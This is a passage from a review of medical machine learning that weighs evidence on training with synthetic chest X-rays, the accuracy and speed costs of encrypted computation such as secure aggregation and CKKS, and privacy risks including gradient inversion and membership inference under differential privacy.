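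Neither difference was statistically significant, but this doesn't establish that the two kinds of training are equivalent. On the first dataset, the 95% intervals were 0.747 to 0.837 and 0.812 to 0.877, so a large loss is still possible. The comparison also tested only the replacement of 220 real X-rays, and developers who can get real X-rays usually have many more. In another part of the same study, a network pretrained on X-rays and adapted with 2,000 real ones reached 0.965 on a small subset of the second dataset.

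The synthetic images had to be cleaned before use because many showed more of the body than a chest X-ray should, and all carried a digital watermark. Without cropping, AUROC on the first dataset was 0.643 instead of 0.792. The classifier scored 0.994 on 50 held-out synthetic X-rays, which again shows why it must be tested on images from real patients.

Peng and colleagues also looked at calibration, which is mostly missing from the other image studies here. The model trained on synthetic images estimated risk more accurately than the one trained on real images for pneumonia and kidney stones, but synthetic-only models generally overestimated risk on the other tasks.

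### What addition and pretraining gain

In the RoentGen-v2 study, mixing synthetic with real X-rays raised AUROC by 2.7% on average, and pretraining on synthetic X-rays before training on real ones raised it by 6.5%. Both figures are relative changes in AUROC, equal to about 0.019 and 0.045, although the abstract calls the second an increase in accuracy. Pretraining probably did better because training ended on real images, whereas in the mixture synthetic images outnumbered real ones by more than eight to one.

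After synthetic pretraining, fewer than 10,000 real X-rays were enough to match the model trained on all 66,760. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography*, report an even more striking saving with their generator, ChexGen. They pretrained classifiers on synthetic X-rays and fine-tuned them on part of MIMIC-CXR:

| Pretraining | Real data for fine-tuning | AUROC |
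|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 1% | 0.591 |
| Synthetic, same size as the real dataset | 1% | 0.761 |
| Synthetic, five times the size | 1% | 0.786 |
| ImageNet photographs | 100% | 0.781 |
| Synthetic, five times the size | 100% | 0.818 |

Data from the other 99% of patients still reached the classifier through the generator, ChexGen, so the result does not show that those patients were unnecessary. ChexGen had learned from about 960,000 image-text pairs, including MIMIC-CXR, and the prompts and labels for the synthetic X-rays came from MIMIC-CXR's real reports.

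The result matters for a small hospital that can download such a generator. Ji and colleagues tested something closer to that situation on MedFMC, a separate dataset with 19 diagnoses. Synthetic pretraining raised AUROC from 0.557 to 0.648 with one real example per diagnosis, and from 0.678 to 0.716 with ten. Despite these gains, neither model would be much use in a clinic.

The benefit of synthetic images usually shrinks as real data becomes plentiful. Prakash, Valanarasu and colleagues added synthetic pneumonia images to different amounts of real data in *Evaluating and Improving the Effectiveness of Synthetic Chest X-Rays*. F1 rose from 0.010 to 0.154 with 1% of the real data and from 0.095 to 0.276 with 10%, but only from 0.326 to 0.344 with all of it. An F1 of 0.010 means the model found almost none of the pneumonia cases. Adding only pneumonia images makes a model more likely to flag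 the disease, so lowering its decision threshold might have achieved some of the same improvement without synthetic images.

### Where could a gain come from?

A generator can't create information about patients it has never seen. Suppose it starts from random parameters and learns only from a hospital's dataset $D$. Its synthetic dataset $S$ then depends on $D$ and on random numbers, and on nothing else. If $P$ stands for the facts about the patient population that a classifier needs to learn, information theory gives

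$$I(P;S) \le I(P;D)$$

where $I$ is the amount of information that one quantity carries about another. Any improvement over the real images must therefore come from outside data, or from making better use of the data the hospital already has.

**Outside data** can influence synthetic images through the generator's pretraining and through classifiers that filter its output. RoentGen-v2 had both. Sometimes the outside data is images from more patients. In *CheXGenBench*, Dutt, Sanchez and colleagues (2025) compared 11 generators, most of which they trained on 237,388 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. They then trained a classifier on 20,000 real X-rays and added 20,000 synthetic ones. Average AUROC rose from 0.73 to as much as 0.76. But the generators' training data included over 200,000 X-rays that the real-only classifier's did not. A fairer comparison would have added 20,000 of those real X-rays instead,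 to show whether generating images has any benefit over collecting more real ones.

**Rebalancing** gives the classifier more examples of rare diseases or patient groups. Prakash and colleagues got their best results on CheXpert by prompting for one disease at a time until every disease was as common as the most frequent one. But generators are worst at the diseases for which rebalancing would help most. Dutt and colleagues used the features of an X-ray network to measure the distance between real and synthetic images, where lower is better. Their best generator scored 45 on X-rays with no finding and 199 on a rare group of abnormalities of the lung's lining. Part of that gap may be an artefact, because this measure also rises when there are fewer images to compare. Giving rare real cases more weight is a simpler alternative that is also worth trying.

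The remaining possibility is **regularisation**, where many variations on the same finding make it harder for a classifier to memorise individual images. Rotating, cropping and recolouring real images also does this and takes little computation, so a generator is only worth using if it works better than these transformations. Moroianu and colleagues mention only a fixed crop, resizing and normalisation when describing their classifier training, so some of their gain might have been possible without a generator.

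### Failures with very little data

Zhang, Hussing and colleagues (2026) compared synthetic images with ordinary image transformations in *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains*. They had 362 photographs of actors and manikins with simulated injuries, taken for a robot that sorts casualties after a disaster. For five tasks, such as recognising severe bleeding, they enlarged the training set to 2,000 images per class. Seven methods used generators, and the main baseline was AugMix, which applies random combinations of ordinary transformations.

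No generator consistently beat AugMix, and the results were erratic. For severe bleeding, images from a GPT model led to the best score of any method with one classifier but a score 15 points below AugMix with another. The validation sets were small and each task had only one split of the subjects, so single wins and losses are weak evidence.

One generator failed because it partly copied its training photographs, and another because its images were far from the real ones. Images that did look right tended to be too easy to classify. The researchers picked about 50 good images from each of several generators and used them to test classifiers trained with AugMix on real photographs. Recall was 11% to 45% higher than on comparable real photographs. A classifier doesn't learn from clean, typical wounds how to recognise one that is half hidden by dirt or photographed from a bad angle.

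A larger dataset of industrial welds gave the same overall result. AugMix reached an average recall of 80.5% across the classes, compared with 77.8% for the best generator. This doesn't contradict the X-ray studies, because chest X-rays show the body in a few standard positions and their generators were trained on tens of thousands of examples or more. Zhang and colleagues limit their conclusion to sparse, highly varied data like theirs, and they didn't tune each generator exhaustively. A hospital with a few hundred images of a rare condition probably has data more like theirs than like RoentGen-v2's.

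### Do the image, the report and the record agree?

Most checks of whether a synthetic patient's data are consistent compare the image with its report, and the match is imperfect. When Moroianu and colleagues ran a disease classifier on RoentGen-v2's images, it identified the diseases named in the prompts with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.88 on real X-rays. Two radiologists rated how well ChexGen's images matched 150 reports on a scale from −2 to 2. Their average ratings were 1.41 and 0.49.

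*Utilizing Synthetic Data for Medical Vision-Language Pre-training* (2023) describes training image and text encoders on real reports paired with synthetic images. On later image tasks, these encoders matched or outperformed encoders trained with real images. Only the images were replaced, as the reports were still anonymised text from real patients.

Poor synthetic images do more harm in multimodal training than in classification. Dutt and colleagues trained a model to write reports from 50,000 real pairs, then added 20,000 synthetic ones. A score for clinical facts shared by the model's and radiologist's reports rose from 0.21 to 0.26 with the three best generators, but fell to 0.19 with an old version of Stable Diffusion. That version had helped classification as much as the best generator did. Dutt and colleagues' explanation is that synthetic X-rays keep the overall shape of the heart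 and lungs but lose fine texture, which a report-writing model needs but a classifier often doesn't. Their abstract calls synthetic data "of limited utility" for multimodal tasks, which understates the results with good generators. In an earlier study, *Diff-CXR* (2024), synthetic pairs raised two measures of word overlap in report writing by less than 0.01.

Changing a patient's details in a prompt can create a mismatch between the report and the synthetic X-ray. RoentGen-v2's prompts kept the radiologist's conclusion while changing the patient's sex, so a report that mentions breast implants could be paired with a man's X-ray. The filter checked age, sex and race, but not whether the report still made sense for the patient.

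The parts of a single synthetic image can be inconsistent with each other. Peng and colleagues generated ultrasound images of narrowed neck arteries. Each image combined a view of the artery, a colour map of blood flow and a graph of its speed. An expert found that each part could look realistic even when the flow didn't match the narrowing shown beside it.

Blood results are harder still, and none of these studies generated them together with images. A natural approach would be to generate a record $r$, then a report $t$ from the record, then an X-ray $v$ from the report. But real data follows

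$$p(r,t,v) = p(r)\,p(t \mid r)\,p(v \mid t, r)$$

and this approach replaces the last term with $p(v \mid t)$. Any link between the X-ray and the blood results that the report doesn't mention then disappears. For example, a hazy patch that the report describes only as "pneumonia or fluid" would look the same on average whatever the blood results showed, so a model couldn't learn to read the two together.

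Giving the generator blood results as well as the report could preserve the link between blood results and X-rays, but the hospital would need real patients with all three to train it. To check whether this worked, developers could train two models on synthetic patients, one using X-rays alone and the other using X-rays and blood results, and train another two the same way on real patients. They could then test all four on the same set of real patients. If adding blood results helps much more when the models are trained on real patients than on synthetic ones, the generator has probably lost the link.

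## Does encrypted computation reduce accuracy, or only speed?

Encryption by itself usually changes a model's results far too little to affect a diagnosis. Accuracy falls mainly when developers simplify a model so that it can run on encrypted data. Encryption adds a few percent to the running time when a server only adds up encrypted updates, but it adds almost two hours to one prediction from a network with 100 million parameters.

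### Adding up updates that the server can't read

Secure aggregation gives a server the sum of the hospitals' updates but none of the individual ones. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) describes a version designed for phones that hides each update with random numbers called masks. Suppose hospitals A, B and C have updates of 5, 3 and −2. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, say 20 for A and B, 7 for A and C, and 11 for B and C. One hospital in the pair adds the number to its update and the other subtracts it.

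| Hospital | Update | Masks | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +20 + 7 | 32 |
| B | 3 | −20 + 11 | −6 |
| C | −2 | −7 − 11 | −20 |
| Sum | 6 | 0 | 6 |

In general, hospital $u$ has an update $x_u$, shares the mask $s_{u,v}$ with hospital $v$, and sends

$$y_u = x_u + \sum_{v>u} s_{u,v} - \sum_{v<u} s_{v,u} \pmod R$$

The last term means numbers start again from zero when they reach $R$, like the hours on a clock. Every masked value is then equally likely whatever the update was, so the 32 gives the server no information about the 5.

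The masks cancel exactly, so the only possible loss of accuracy compared with ordinary federated averaging comes from rounding the hospitals' updates to whole numbers before masking. For 16-bit numbers, Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol needed 1.73 to 1.98 times as much communication as sending the updates unmasked.

If C loses its connection before sending anything, the server gets 32 − 6 = 26 instead of 8, because the masks 7 and 11 no longer cancel. The protocol therefore has every participant give the others shares of its secrets in advance. With three hospitals, the secret could be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each hospital would hold one point on the line. A single point is consistent with any secret, but two determine the line, so A and B can help the server remove C's masks. Each update also carries a second mask, so a server that falsely reports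 C as missing can't use this procedure to read C's update.

The sum can still reveal information about the other hospitals' updates. If A learns that the total is 6, it can subtract its own 5 and conclude that B and C sent 1 between them. With only two hospitals, each could work out the other's update exactly. *A multiparty homomorphic encryption approach to confidential federated Kaplan–Meier survival analysis* (Veeraragavan, Boudko and Nygård, 2026) tested this subtraction on simulated groups of 2 to 100 hospitals that shared total counts of patients and events over time. The subtraction recovered the other hospitals' combined counts exactly every time.

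Encryption of any kind hides only the inputs, not what the finished model reveals.

### Calculating with hidden numbers

Training or running a whole model also requires multiplication, for which there are three main approaches.

**Secret sharing** splits every value into random shares and gives them to different computers. For example, 5 could become 12 and −7, and 3 could become −4 and 7. To add the values, each computer adds its own two shares, which gives 8 and 0, and these sum to 8. Multiplication is harder because (12 − 7) × (−4 + 7) includes terms such as 12 × 7, whose factors are on different computers. The computers have to exchange disguised numbers for each multiplication, so a large model generates a lot of traffic. The hospitals must trust that the computers' operators won't all combine their shares.

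**Homomorphic encryption** lets one computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without this exchange. The usual scheme for real numbers is CKKS, named after its inventors Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song. It packs thousands of numbers into one encrypted block, or ciphertext, and operates on all of them at once. Its results are approximate because encryption adds a small random error to each number. (Other schemes, such as BFV and BGV, are exact but work with whole numbers.)

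**Trusted hardware** runs the ordinary model on decrypted data inside a secure enclave, so accuracy shouldn't change. *Safeguarding biomedical AI* (Ay, Topaloglu and Zhang, 2026), a review of 87 studies, rates it as a mature defence against insiders during training, but concludes that combinations of methods that include it still lack full end-to-end assurance.

### Where accuracy can be lost

A CKKS ciphertext allows only a limited number of multiplications in a row, called its multiplicative depth. After that, it needs to be refreshed, either with a slow calculation called bootstrapping or with help from whoever holds the decryption key. CKKS also can't directly calculate functions that need more than addition and multiplication, such as ReLU, an activation function that many neural networks use to replace negative numbers with zero.

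Developers therefore substitute polynomials. A polynomial of higher degree can follow the original function more closely but uses more depth. Lu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Framework for Multi-Institutional Medical Time-Series Analysis via Homomorphic Encryption*, replaced ReLU with

$$f(x) = 0.5x + 0.0042x^2$$

At x = 100, this function gives 92 where ReLU gives 100, which is fairly close. But at 40 it gives 26.7 instead of 40, and at −40 it gives −13.3 instead of 0. In a test of the network's stability, the function's inputs ranged from about −42 to 39 for series of the original length. The encrypted network is therefore a different model from the ReLU network and has to learn with the new function from the start.

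A developer can tell whether simplification or encryption reduced a model's accuracy by testing three versions on the same patients: the original model, the simplified model without encryption, and the simplified model with encryption. The difference in accuracy between the first two is the effect of simplification, and the difference between the last two is the effect of encryption.

The errors in CKKS only protect the ciphertext, unlike the noise in differential privacy, which deliberately changes what the model learns. Developers can shrink these errors by using larger encryption settings, which are slower. Lu and colleagues' protocol also adds much larger noise when the parties refresh a ciphertext, more than 500,000 times the largest value it has to hide, but the parties then cancel this noise, much like the masks in secure aggregation.

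### How much encryption changes the result

When researchers keep the calculation the same and only encrypt it, the results barely change. In one training run on intensive-care data, Lu and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.849157 with encryption noise and 0.849154 without it. Veeraragavan and colleagues calculated survival curves for 60,000 artificial patients at up to 500 simulated sites, with an error of around 0.00000001. *Secure bioinformatics* reports that encrypted tests of genetic risk scores on two real cohorts had over 99.9% accuracy relative to the unencrypted analysis.

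Federated averaging is an easy case for encrypted computation because the server mostly adds. In *A Privacy-Centric Approach* (2025), the averaged model was 65.92% accurate without encryption, with homomorphic encryption, and with a hybrid scheme in which the sites encrypt their updates conventionally. In *FedHENet* (2026), encryption made each site's message about 2.25 times as large but added less than 5% to the computing time.

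Nguyen, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *PRICE*, tested encrypted predictions on five non-medical image datasets, from handwritten digits to Australian landmarks. The encrypted predictions matched the accuracy of unencrypted ones on all five. The cloud calculated only the network's last layer, which needs no activation function. A trusted computer, which could be a hospital's own gateway, ran the rest of the network on the unencrypted image. This design is fast, but the model's owner has to hand over most of the network.

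### A six-point loss on tissue images

Amin, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Vision Transformer Learning Leveraging Lightweight Homomorphic Encryption in Medical AI*, report a much larger loss. They divided 3,311 microscope images of lung tissue among three simulated hospitals. Each hospital trained a vision transformer to recognise normal tissue and two types of cancer. This kind of network splits an image into patches and relates them to each other. It summarised each image as 768 numbers, which the hospital encrypted with CKKS and a server classified without decrypting.

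Amin and colleagues report accuracy of 90.02% with encryption and 96.12% without it, and they call the latter the upper bound. Encryption increased prediction time from 1.8 ms to 66 ms per image, which is about 37 times as long but still fast enough for most clinical uses.

Amin and colleagues replaced softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, with a quadratic. This is a more likely cause of the loss than CKKS's approximation error, which they blame, because Nguyen and colleagues also used CKKS to classify encrypted image features and lost no accuracy. Softmax keeps the scores in order, but a quadratic might not. With the invented quadratic 0.1 + 0.1x + 0.02x², a score of 3 becomes 0.58 and a score of −9 becomes 0.82, so the least likely diagnosis would rank first. The server could have skipped this step and let the hospital decrypt the three scores and pick the highest.

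The comparison has more serious problems. According to the paper, the server averages the summaries of every hospital's first image, then those of every hospital's second image, and so on, and classifies the averages. The images averaged together can come from different patients, but a hospital needs a separate prediction for each patient. The paper also describes no split into training and test images. A score of 96.12% isn't possible on the 1,092 averaged samples, since 1,049 correct predictions would give 96.06% and 1,050 would give 96.15%. The two accuracies therefore probably come from different samples, so the six-point gap is poor evidence that encryption makes models less accurate.

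The encrypted summary takes 326 KB per image. What the paper calls encrypted gradients take 9,794 KB and led to an accuracy of 85.35%. But this "gradient" has 120,000 numbers, the same number as one of the images, while a transformer of this size has about 85 million parameters. Encrypting an update to all of them in the same way would take about 6.8 GB, though a hospital would send it once per round, not once per image.

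### Training on encrypted data

Encrypted training can avoid the accuracy loss that occurs with federated averaging when data differ between hospitals. In Lu and colleagues' protocol, each hospital computes an encrypted gradient on its own patients, and the parties combine the gradients after every step. The hospitals' models therefore can't diverge, and the final model should match one trained on pooled data with the same network and the same batches of patients.

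The largest example comes from genetics. *Secure and Federated Genome-Wide Association Studies for Biobank-Scale Datasets* (Cho, Froelicher and colleagues, 2022) combined homomorphic encryption with secret sharing to look for genetic variants linked to body mass index. The study divided 409,548 UK Biobank participants among six simulated centres. The encrypted analysis took six days, and its results closely matched those from pooled, unencrypted data.

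Another analysis, of 275,812 people, found 24,357 significant locations in the genome when all six centres worked together, but only 2,600 when each worked alone. A hospital that can't pool its data might well accept a several-day wait for that gain. But these analyses use forms of regression, which are much easier to run under encryption than a neural network.

Lu and colleagues trained recurrent neural networks, which read a patient's measurements in order of time. They also tried a "sliced" version that divides a long series into short pieces for parallel processing. Encryption noise had made almost no difference in their first test, so they compared the networks using the same polynomials but without encryption. The table gives AUROC averaged over 50 runs.

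| Prediction | Standard, ReLU | Standard, polynomial | Sliced, ReLU | Sliced, polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.8404 | 0.8468 | 0.8065 | 0.8480 |
| Sepsis | 0.7576 | 0.7661 | 0.6030 | 0.7762 |
| Death within 28 days | 0.7821 | 0.7890 | 0.7516 | 0.7865 |
| Sudden low blood pressure | 0.8415 | 0.8321 | 0.8356 | 0.8518 |

The increase from 0.8404 to 0.8480 highlighted in the abstract is between two models that differ in both activation function and network. In the standard network, changing only the activation function to the polynomial raised AUROC by 0.006 to 0.009 on three tasks and lowered it by 0.009 on the fourth.

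Lu and colleagues suggest that the simple polynomial acts as regularisation, which is plausible because the sliced ReLU network overfitted badly. But anyone can use the same polynomial without encryption. Lu and colleagues also found that adding ordinary regularisation made networks with more accurate activation functions perform about as well. All the scores are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers used the test patients to decide when to stop training and reported the highest AUROC.

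An encrypted training step took about a minute with two hospitals contributing 125 patients each. The first task has 8,000 training patients, so one pass through the data takes 32 steps. The sliced network needed about 28 passes, compared with about eight without the polynomial, so training would take around 15 hours. That is manageable for one run, but trying 20 combinations of settings would take more than 12 days.

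### Encrypting a whole network

Predictions become much slower when the hospital doesn't run most of the network itself. In *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model*, Galanopoulos, Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) encrypted a stretch of 600 DNA letters and classified it with a transformer. The prediction took 1 hour and 51 minutes, and its score differed from the unencrypted one by less than one part in 100 million. They tested only one input, but an error that small could change a case's label only if its score were almost exactly on the decision boundary.

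They kept the model's original functions by dividing the work. The server added and multiplied encrypted numbers. For any other function, the owner of the DNA data decrypted the intermediate result, calculated the function exactly, and encrypted the answer. This exchange happened more than 10,000 times. Both sides ran on the same machine, so the time doesn't include network delay. A version that used polynomials and no exchanges ran out of the graphics processor's 80 GB of memory before it got through the whole model.

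The exchanges protect the patient's data but not the model. The hospital sees so many intermediate results that it could copy the model fairly easily. If the provider doesn't mind that, it could give the hospital the model to run without encryption.

Other encrypted networks are faster. Nguyen and colleagues cite a system that ran ResNet-50, a common image network, in 56 seconds per image with 74.1% accuracy on 3,000 images of everyday objects. *Homomorphic Encryption in Healthcare Industry Applications for Protecting Data Privacy* (Rauthan, 2025) describes a network for PCR tests that took about 20 to 30 seconds per prediction and lost some accuracy, possibly because the developers had rounded its parameters to make encryption practical.

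Developers can save more time by choosing a very small network. *Homomorphic Encryptions for Privacy Preserving Vision* (Shah, Virani and Srivastava, 2026) tested one on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. The network had three layers with learned parameters and used squaring instead of ReLU as its activation function. Accuracy was 56.12% without encryption and 54.1% with it, and each encrypted prediction took 7.57 seconds.

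This two-point fall may be due to chance. The accuracy with encryption comes from a test on 1,000 images, which has a margin of error of about three points either way. The accuracy without encryption can't come from the same 1,000 images, because 56.12% of 1,000 is not a whole number. On three simpler datasets, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 1.8.

Using a small network probably reduced accuracy far more than encryption did, since ordinary networks have exceeded 90% on CIFAR-10 for years. A baseline of 56.12%, the small network's accuracy, leaves out that loss.

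### Several kinds of data

There is very little evidence on encrypted multimodal models. *Clinical research on secure multi-party computation technology for auxiliary respiratory pathogen diagnosis* (Zhai and Zhang, 2026) describes the closest example, a system tested at one children's hospital. It combined encrypted laboratory results, symptoms and treatment rules for 1,380 children with suspected respiratory infections. The system took 2.3 seconds per case and agreed with the final diagnosis 94.7% of the time.

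The system used a score with fixed weights, such as 0.30 for the infection markers, so the study can't show whether encryption affects a trained model. The paper's description of the system is also inconsistent. The system multiplies values by a million to turn them into whole numbers, but with the stated encryption settings, numbers start again from zero at 65,537. A value of 1 would come out as about 0.017 unless the system splits large numbers into parts, which the paper doesn't mention.

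A hospital could encrypt a multimodal model with little extra computation by copying Nguyen and colleagues' design. It would run the X-ray and blood-test encoders itself, encrypt the embeddings, and have the cloud calculate only a final linear layer. But unless the hospital combines the two types of data before encrypting them, that layer has the same weakness as late fusion, because it can only add up the separate evidence from each type.

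A transformer can learn how one kind of data changes the meaning of another, but it has to multiply encrypted numbers together, which is slow. In Galanopoulos and colleagues' model, 97% of these multiplications were in attention, which relates pairs of pieces in the input. The number of pairs grows with the square of the input's length, so a patient record twice as long would have about four times as many. Developers may therefore choose late fusion to save time, and the model could lose accuracy before they encrypt anything.

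## What can still leak, and how strong must the protection be?

A hospital can block known attacks that reconstruct patients' images by adding a small amount of noise, which hardly changes accuracy. Hiding whether a patient's data was used in training takes much more noise, enough to cause the large accuracy losses seen at strict privacy budgets.

| Leak | What an attacker needs | Who might have it |
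|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of training images | One hospital's separate update | The server's operator, or the other hospital in a federation of two |
| Membership inference, which tells whether a patient's data was used in training | The patient's record and the model's predictions | A partner hospital, or someone with stolen records |
| Exposure through synthetic data | The synthetic dataset and some knowledge of the patient | Anyone who receives the dataset |

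### Reconstructing images from updates

If an attacker sees a model update computed from a single X-ray, they can search for an image that would have produced the same update. The search is harder when the update combines many images, and harder still when the attacker has only the finished model, which combines the updates from all of training. Even so, researchers have extracted training examples from finished language models and image generators.

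The nearly perfect copies in early demonstrations often came from simple networks or unrealistic conditions. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct ordinary photographs from updates that were each based on a single image. They tested five modern networks and recovered recognisable structure from only one. Small design choices mattered a lot. In one older network, changing the order of two operations made the attack fail.

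The seven researchers conclude that reconstruction is unlikely if the server follows the agreed procedure. Five of them work for Scaleout Systems, which develops federated learning software, so they have an interest in this result. The researchers excluded servers that tamper with the model and attackers who use a generator trained on similar images. The second exclusion matters for hospitals because chest X-rays look much alike and large public collections exist. A generator could fill in a plausible chest, though it might be unclear which details came from the patient.

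This risk has already affected a Swedish pilot, described by Valadi and colleagues, in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict readmission after heart failure. The Swedish data protection authority concluded that the local models' weights might contain sensitive information that an attacker could expose, and the providers did not extend the project. Secure aggregation would not have hidden the providers' updates from each other, because there were only two of them.

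### How little noise stops reconstruction?

Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging*, measured accuracy and reconstruction risk together on three datasets:

- RadImageNet, with over 1.3 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images and 165 possible labels
- HAM10000, with 10,015 photographs of skin lesions, which they sorted by whether the patient needed immediate treatment
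- MSD Liver, with 131 CT scans on which a model outlines the liver and any tumours

The attacker was a server that secretly changed the network and made each hospital train on one image at a time. A hospital that inspected the network would notice. Ziller and colleagues also calculated a theoretical limit for a worst-case attacker who already has the image and only needs to match it to the model.

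The table gives results in percent. MCC, the Matthews correlation coefficient, is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect classification. Where a column lists two budgets, the larger one is for RadImageNet.

| Dataset and measure | No privacy | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | ε = 20 or 32 | ε = 10⁹ or 10¹² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadImageNet, MCC | 71.8 | 65.0 | 68.8 | 70.0 | 70.8 |
| RadImageNet, worst-case reconstruction | 100 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 13.2 | 100 |
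| HAM10000, MCC | 51.7 | 15.6 | 37.5 | 42.8 | 52.0 |
| HAM10000, worst-case reconstruction | 100 | 0.03 | 1.2 | 22.3 | 100 |
| Liver, Dice | 91.6 | 42.8 | 74.7 | 79.1 | 91.2 |
| Tumour, Dice | 28.4 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 5.6 | 29.7 |
| MSD Liver, worst-case reconstruction | 100 | 1.7 | 18.0 | 74.2 | 100 |

Without noise, the actual attack recovered essentially every image. With noise, it recovered none at any privacy budget in the table, even at ε = 10⁹. It started to work again at ε = 10¹⁵, recovering 39% of the liver scans with an error of 10% or less.

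An ε of a billion gives no meaningful mathematical guarantee. It allows one patient's data to make a result up to e^1,000,000,000 times as likely, a number with over 400 million digits, so the worst-case limit is 100%. The noise is still effective against this attack because the attacker has to recover thousands of pixel values, and small errors in each of them ruin the image.

The loss of accuracy at these budgets was small, and it was statistically significant only on RadImageNet, where the private and non-private models also used different networks. On the other two datasets, a loss of a point or two could have gone undetected because each setting had only five runs and the tumour scores varied by two to three points between runs.

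Ziller and colleagues conclude that training a model on sensitive data without any differential privacy is "negligent". The journal version, *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging* (2024), keeps this conclusion but warns that it does not justify arbitrarily large privacy budgets, because a future attack could come closer to the theoretical limit.

The argument is strongest for a hospital that can't check what the server is doing. When the server used the real batch size of 3,328 images, the attack recovered less than 5% of RadImageNet even without noise, down from nearly all of it. However, 5% of the dataset's 1.3 million images would still be 65,000.

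A more serious objection is that a privacy budget large enough to preserve accuracy may give no protection against membership inference. This attack tries to learn only whether a patient was in the training data, and it can still succeed when there is enough noise to prevent image reconstruction. Ziller and colleagues accept this limit but think membership inference has very little practical relevance, because the attacker must already have the patient's record.

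### Does membership inference matter?

Knowing that a patient's record was in the training data can reveal something the record itself doesn't. *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), a press release from the Technical University of Munich, gives the example of a model that uses blood tests to predict whether cancer immunotherapy will work. A blood test alone may not show that someone has cancer, but if it was in that model's training data, the person probably has or had cancer. An insurer that learned this could charge more, and the patient might never find out why.

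Learning that a person's data was used to train a model reveals much less about them if the model was trained on everyone who visited a general hospital than if it was trained on a narrower group of patients. The same attack can therefore be harmless or serious, depending on whose data was used.

The attack works because models tend to make slightly more confident predictions for patients they were trained on. An attacker judges whether the confidence is unusually high by comparing it with that of other models trained on similar data. The attacker therefore needs the model, the patient's record and similar data. A partner hospital could have all three for a patient it also treats, though it may have little reason to try the attack. An outsider would first have to obtain the record, for example from a data breach.

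#### Why averages hide the risk

Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, tested membership inference on seven medical datasets, including X-rays, ECGs and health records. Two of the researchers behind the reconstruction study, Daniel Rueckert and Georgios Kaissis, also led this one. For each dataset they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients, and compared the models that had seen a given record with those that hadn't. They measured the attack's success on that record as

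$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{in}} - \mu_{\text{out}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{in}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{out}}^2}}\right)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and spread of the confidence in each group of models, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the groups don't differ, the AUC is 0.5. If the averages are two standard deviations apart, it is 0.92.

On average the attack did little better than chance, but for a few patients it was almost always right. If the attack had an AUC of 0.99 for one patient in 100 and 0.50 for the rest, the average would be 0.505, which looks safe despite the high risk to that one patient. In the press release, Rueckert calls this "not a tolerable risk", a clear change from the earlier study's view of membership inference.

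The risk grew with model size. In a dataset of skin images, no images had an AUC of 0.95 or higher with the smallest network, but one in ten did with the largest. The larger networks also diagnosed more accurately.

Patient-level scores use each patient's most exposed record, so patients with many records are more likely to score high by chance. This can't explain scores near 1. In a later audit that used the same method, only one patient in 100 scored above about 0.61 when membership was assigned at random.

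Knolle and colleagues also attacked two public chest X-ray models, using one other public model for comparison, and reached average AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. The members and non-members came from different hospitals, so the attack may partly have detected the hospital rather than membership.

#### What ε would be enough?

Differential privacy limits membership inference directly. Ignoring the small allowance δ, its definition implies that no attack can exceed

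$$\text{AUC} \le \frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

The limit is 0.73 at ε = 1, 0.98 at ε = 4 and 0.9997 at ε = 8. Real attacks usually do worse than the limit, so a model at ε = 8 may resist them well, but the guarantee itself barely restricts how accurately an attacker could infer membership.

If ε = 1 applies only to each image, the limit for a patient with four images is 0.98, the same as for ε = 4. Knolle and colleagues found that at ε = 1 per record, the attack's success on some patients exceeded the limit for a single record. They conclude that full protection against membership inference requires a guarantee for each patient.

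There is less evidence on how well attacks work between these extremes. Mohammadi and colleagues found that studies of medical models rarely tested their defences at several budgets, and that many left out details needed to repeat the attack.

### Reducing leakage without noise

Developers can sometimes reduce leakage without losing accuracy. Askari and Golnari (2026) trained small classifiers on top of fixed, pretrained chest X-ray encoders in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*. The table shows results on the CheXpert dataset for two of the encoders: RAD-DINO, trained on X-rays, and BiomedCLIP, trained on biomedical images and their text.

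| Encoder and classifier | Diagnostic AUROC | Average attack AUC | Patients with an attack AUC of 0.9 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO, one layer | 0.772 | 0.694 | 1.4% |
| RAD-DINO, two layers | 0.766 | 0.907 | 59.6% |
| BiomedCLIP, one layer | 0.733 | 0.568 | 0.0% |
| BiomedCLIP, two layers | 0.731 | 0.698 | 2.9% |

On CheXpert, the extra layer made RAD-DINO's classifier leak far more without improving its diagnoses, so a developer who compared only diagnostic AUROC would have no reason to avoid the leakier model. On a second dataset, the extra layer raised AUROC slightly, by 0.005 with RAD-DINO and 0.017 with BiomedCLIP.

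These figures cover only the patients whose data trained the classifier. The RAD-DINO encoder's training data included CheXpert, and the audit doesn't measure what the encoder may have memorised from it. A hospital that downloads an encoder would need a separate audit to measure this memorisation.

### Are multimodal models more exposed?

A patient's X-ray, notes and blood results together are more distinctive than any of them alone, which could make a multimodal model easier to attack. But the attacker may also need more of the patient's record. Knolle and colleagues found that some patients remained highly exposed even when the attacker had only part of their data, such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs. Each model they tested used only one kind of data, so the result may not apply to multimodal models.

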